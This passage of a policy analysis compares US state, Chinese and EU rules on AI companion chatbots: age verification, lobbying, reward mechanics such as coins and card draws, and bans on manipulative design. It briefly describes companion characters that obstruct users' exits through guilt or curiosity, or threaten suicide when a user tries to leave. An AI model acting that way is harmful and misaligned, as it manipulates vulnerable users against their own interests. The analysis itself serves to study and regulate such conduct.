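If a law protects only minors, companies have a reason not to find out which users are minors. Under California's 2025 law, the extra duties toward minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. Oregon's wording is better in this respect because it applies when a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, for example when the user mentions a maths test and a tenth-grade teacher.

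New York's law goes furthest, barring a company from offering any of the listed features until it has checked that the user is an adult. The company can't rely on the user's word alone. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that companies must offer several ways to verify age, at least one of which doesn't depend solely on government identification. Replika's old system would not be enough, because a child could get past it by entering a false date of birth.

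The Business Council objects that this forces every adult to hand over sensitive information before using a normal chatbot. The law reduces that risk by requiring companies to use the information only for the check and, with limited exceptions, to delete it immediately afterward. A leak before deletion could still connect people's identities to an app they use for romance. Colorado and Georgia chose a middle course. Tobey and colleagues report that both require "commercially reasonable" efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of access to sexual content justifies it.

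### Industry influence

Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, alleges that large technology companies "killed or gutted" chatbot safety bills in state after state. The near-identical clauses in the Nebraska and federal bills suggest a common template, and their narrow scope suits companion apps well. But legislators often copy each other's bills, so the shared wording isn't enough to establish who wrote it first. The trade groups' letters prove that they openly lobbied against stronger rules, but not that companies drafted the weaker ones.

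A company's support for a bill doesn't prove that the bill is weak. OpenAI backed California's SB 1119, which includes time limits and, according to the Associated Press, independent audits. A large company may be able to afford these requirements and welcome a rule that also binds its smaller rivals. Campaigners also shape bills. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the New York bill as written in partnership with the state's attorney general, whose office will enforce it.

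### Adults

The rewards clauses cover only minors, but most of the people in the research on dependence were adults, including all of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees and all the participants in the British trial. Replika's maker has described it as adults-only, and Character.AI no longer offers minors open-ended chat. The clauses will therefore change little in either app, except where children get past the age checks.

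There are good reasons to treat adults differently. They can buy lottery tickets and play games with card draws, many enjoy their AI companions, and a total ban on rewards would remove features that most users can probably handle. States could instead require a switch that turns off points and streaks, as Replika apparently already offers for levels, or require apps to show the odds and the price in real money beside each card draw. These rules would inform adults or give them a choice, and they would be easier to defend in court than a ban.

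### China and the European Union

China's draft rules on human-like AI services covered adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published them for comment in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Providers would also have to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave emotional companions easily.

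The rule about leaving is broader than Oregon's because it would also cover a character that obstructs an exit by using curiosity rather than guilt. The rule about design goals has the same weakness as the American intent clauses. MiniMax could say that affection points in Xingye exist to make the story more enjoyable, and a regulator would need internal records or usage data to show otherwise.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, for users of any age, if the techniques meet certain conditions. They must have the "objective" or "effect" of seriously impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company can therefore break the law without intending that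 effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A daily gift of 50 coins would almost certainly pass this test. Users can see and understand it, and the harm from any one gift is tiny. The coin counter also may not be part of an AI system. A character that threatens suicide when a user tries to break up with it is much more likely to fail the test. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, but it doesn't mention loneliness.

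The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could regulate reward mechanics more directly. In 2025 the Commission held a public consultation on dark patterns, addictive design, virtual currencies and paid random prizes, and in its work programme it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Rules on those subjects could cover Linky's coin packs and card draws without anyone having to decide whether a chatbot had manipulated the buyer. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, which usually takes more than a year.
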